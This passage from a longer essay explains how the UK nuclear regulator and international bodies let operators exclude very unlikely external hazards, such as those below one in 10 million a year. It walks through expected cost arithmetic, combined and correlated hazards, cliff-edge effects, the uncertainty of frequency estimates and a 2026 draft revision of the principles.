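Nuclear regulators have an explicit rule for ignoring unlikely outcomes. In Britain, *External Hazards*, the Office for Nuclear Regulation's guidance for its inspectors, covers floods, earthquakes, aircraft crashes and other dangers from outside a plant. Operators can exclude a hazard from further analysis if it doesn't contribute significantly to the plant's overall risk. For a discrete hazard, one possible ground is a frequency below 10⁻⁷ (one in 10 million) a year, with meteor strikes a likely example. The other ground is that the hazard couldn't seriously threaten nuclear safety, however often it occurs.

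ONR justifies the figure by saying that at this frequency the risk is negligible "for a single class of accident". As a rough check, if an accident would do £100 billion of damage, a hazard that causes one with a frequency of 10⁻⁷ a year has an expected cost of £10,000 a year. Ignoring it is a mistake only if protection would cost less than that. At a frequency of 10⁻⁴, the expected cost would be £10 million a year.

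The cut-off applies to a "single class" of hazard, but a hundred such hazards would together have a frequency of 10⁻⁵ and an expected cost of £1 million a year. Applying the cut-off to each hazard separately leaves out this combined risk, and philosophers raise the same problem about ignoring small risks one at a time. ONR guards against it with the wider test of overall risk. Operators also have to carry out a probabilistic safety analysis, which covers many possible accidents together.

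They must also consider combinations of hazards. If an earthquake and a flood are independent and each has a yearly probability of 10⁻⁴, the probability of both occurring in the same year is 10⁻⁸. But if the earthquake has a one-in-ten chance of breaking a dam upstream, the yearly frequency of an earthquake followed by a flood is 10⁻⁵, a hundred times the cut-off. The 1996 model would treat the two as independent facts unless the user added a rule connecting them.

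Severe consequences affect how operators treat hazards above the cut-off. A plant must withstand natural hazards as severe as those expected, on a cautious estimate, once in 10,000 years. Between that level and the cut-off of one in 10 million, operators must still analyse hazards that could affect nuclear safety. They also look for cliff edges, where a slightly worse event would do far more damage, such as a flood just high enough to top a wall. This resembles Bonet and Geffner's test of changing one input slightly to see whether the decision changes, but engineers can also measure how much worse the result becomes. Below the cut-off, operators can exclude a hazard however severe it is.

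The rule saves less work than it appears to, because operators have to study a hazard before they can show that it is rare enough to ignore. ONR notes that this screening is often a major part of the analysis. Instrument records typically go back only 100 to 150 years, so frequency estimates for events expected once in 10,000 years or less often are very uncertain. If an estimate of 10⁻⁷ is too low by a factor of a hundred, the operator has excluded a hazard whose true frequency is 10⁻⁵.

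In 2026 ONR consulted on a revision of the principles behind this guidance, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*. Under the draft, operators should screen hazards, both singly and in combination, by their contribution to risk, and justify every exclusion. Plants should be designed to withstand man-made hazards with a frequency above 10⁻⁵ a year, unless the consequences would stay within set limits without protection. Operators of sites with several facilities would also have to assess the risk from the whole site, unless the facilities are completely independent.

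The IAEA's *Hazards Associated with Human Induced External Events in Site Evaluation* (2023) screens hazards by distance as well as probability, so a source of danger can be excluded because it is far away. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency regards effective screening as a way to make risk modelling more efficient, but finds that the criteria in use vary widely.
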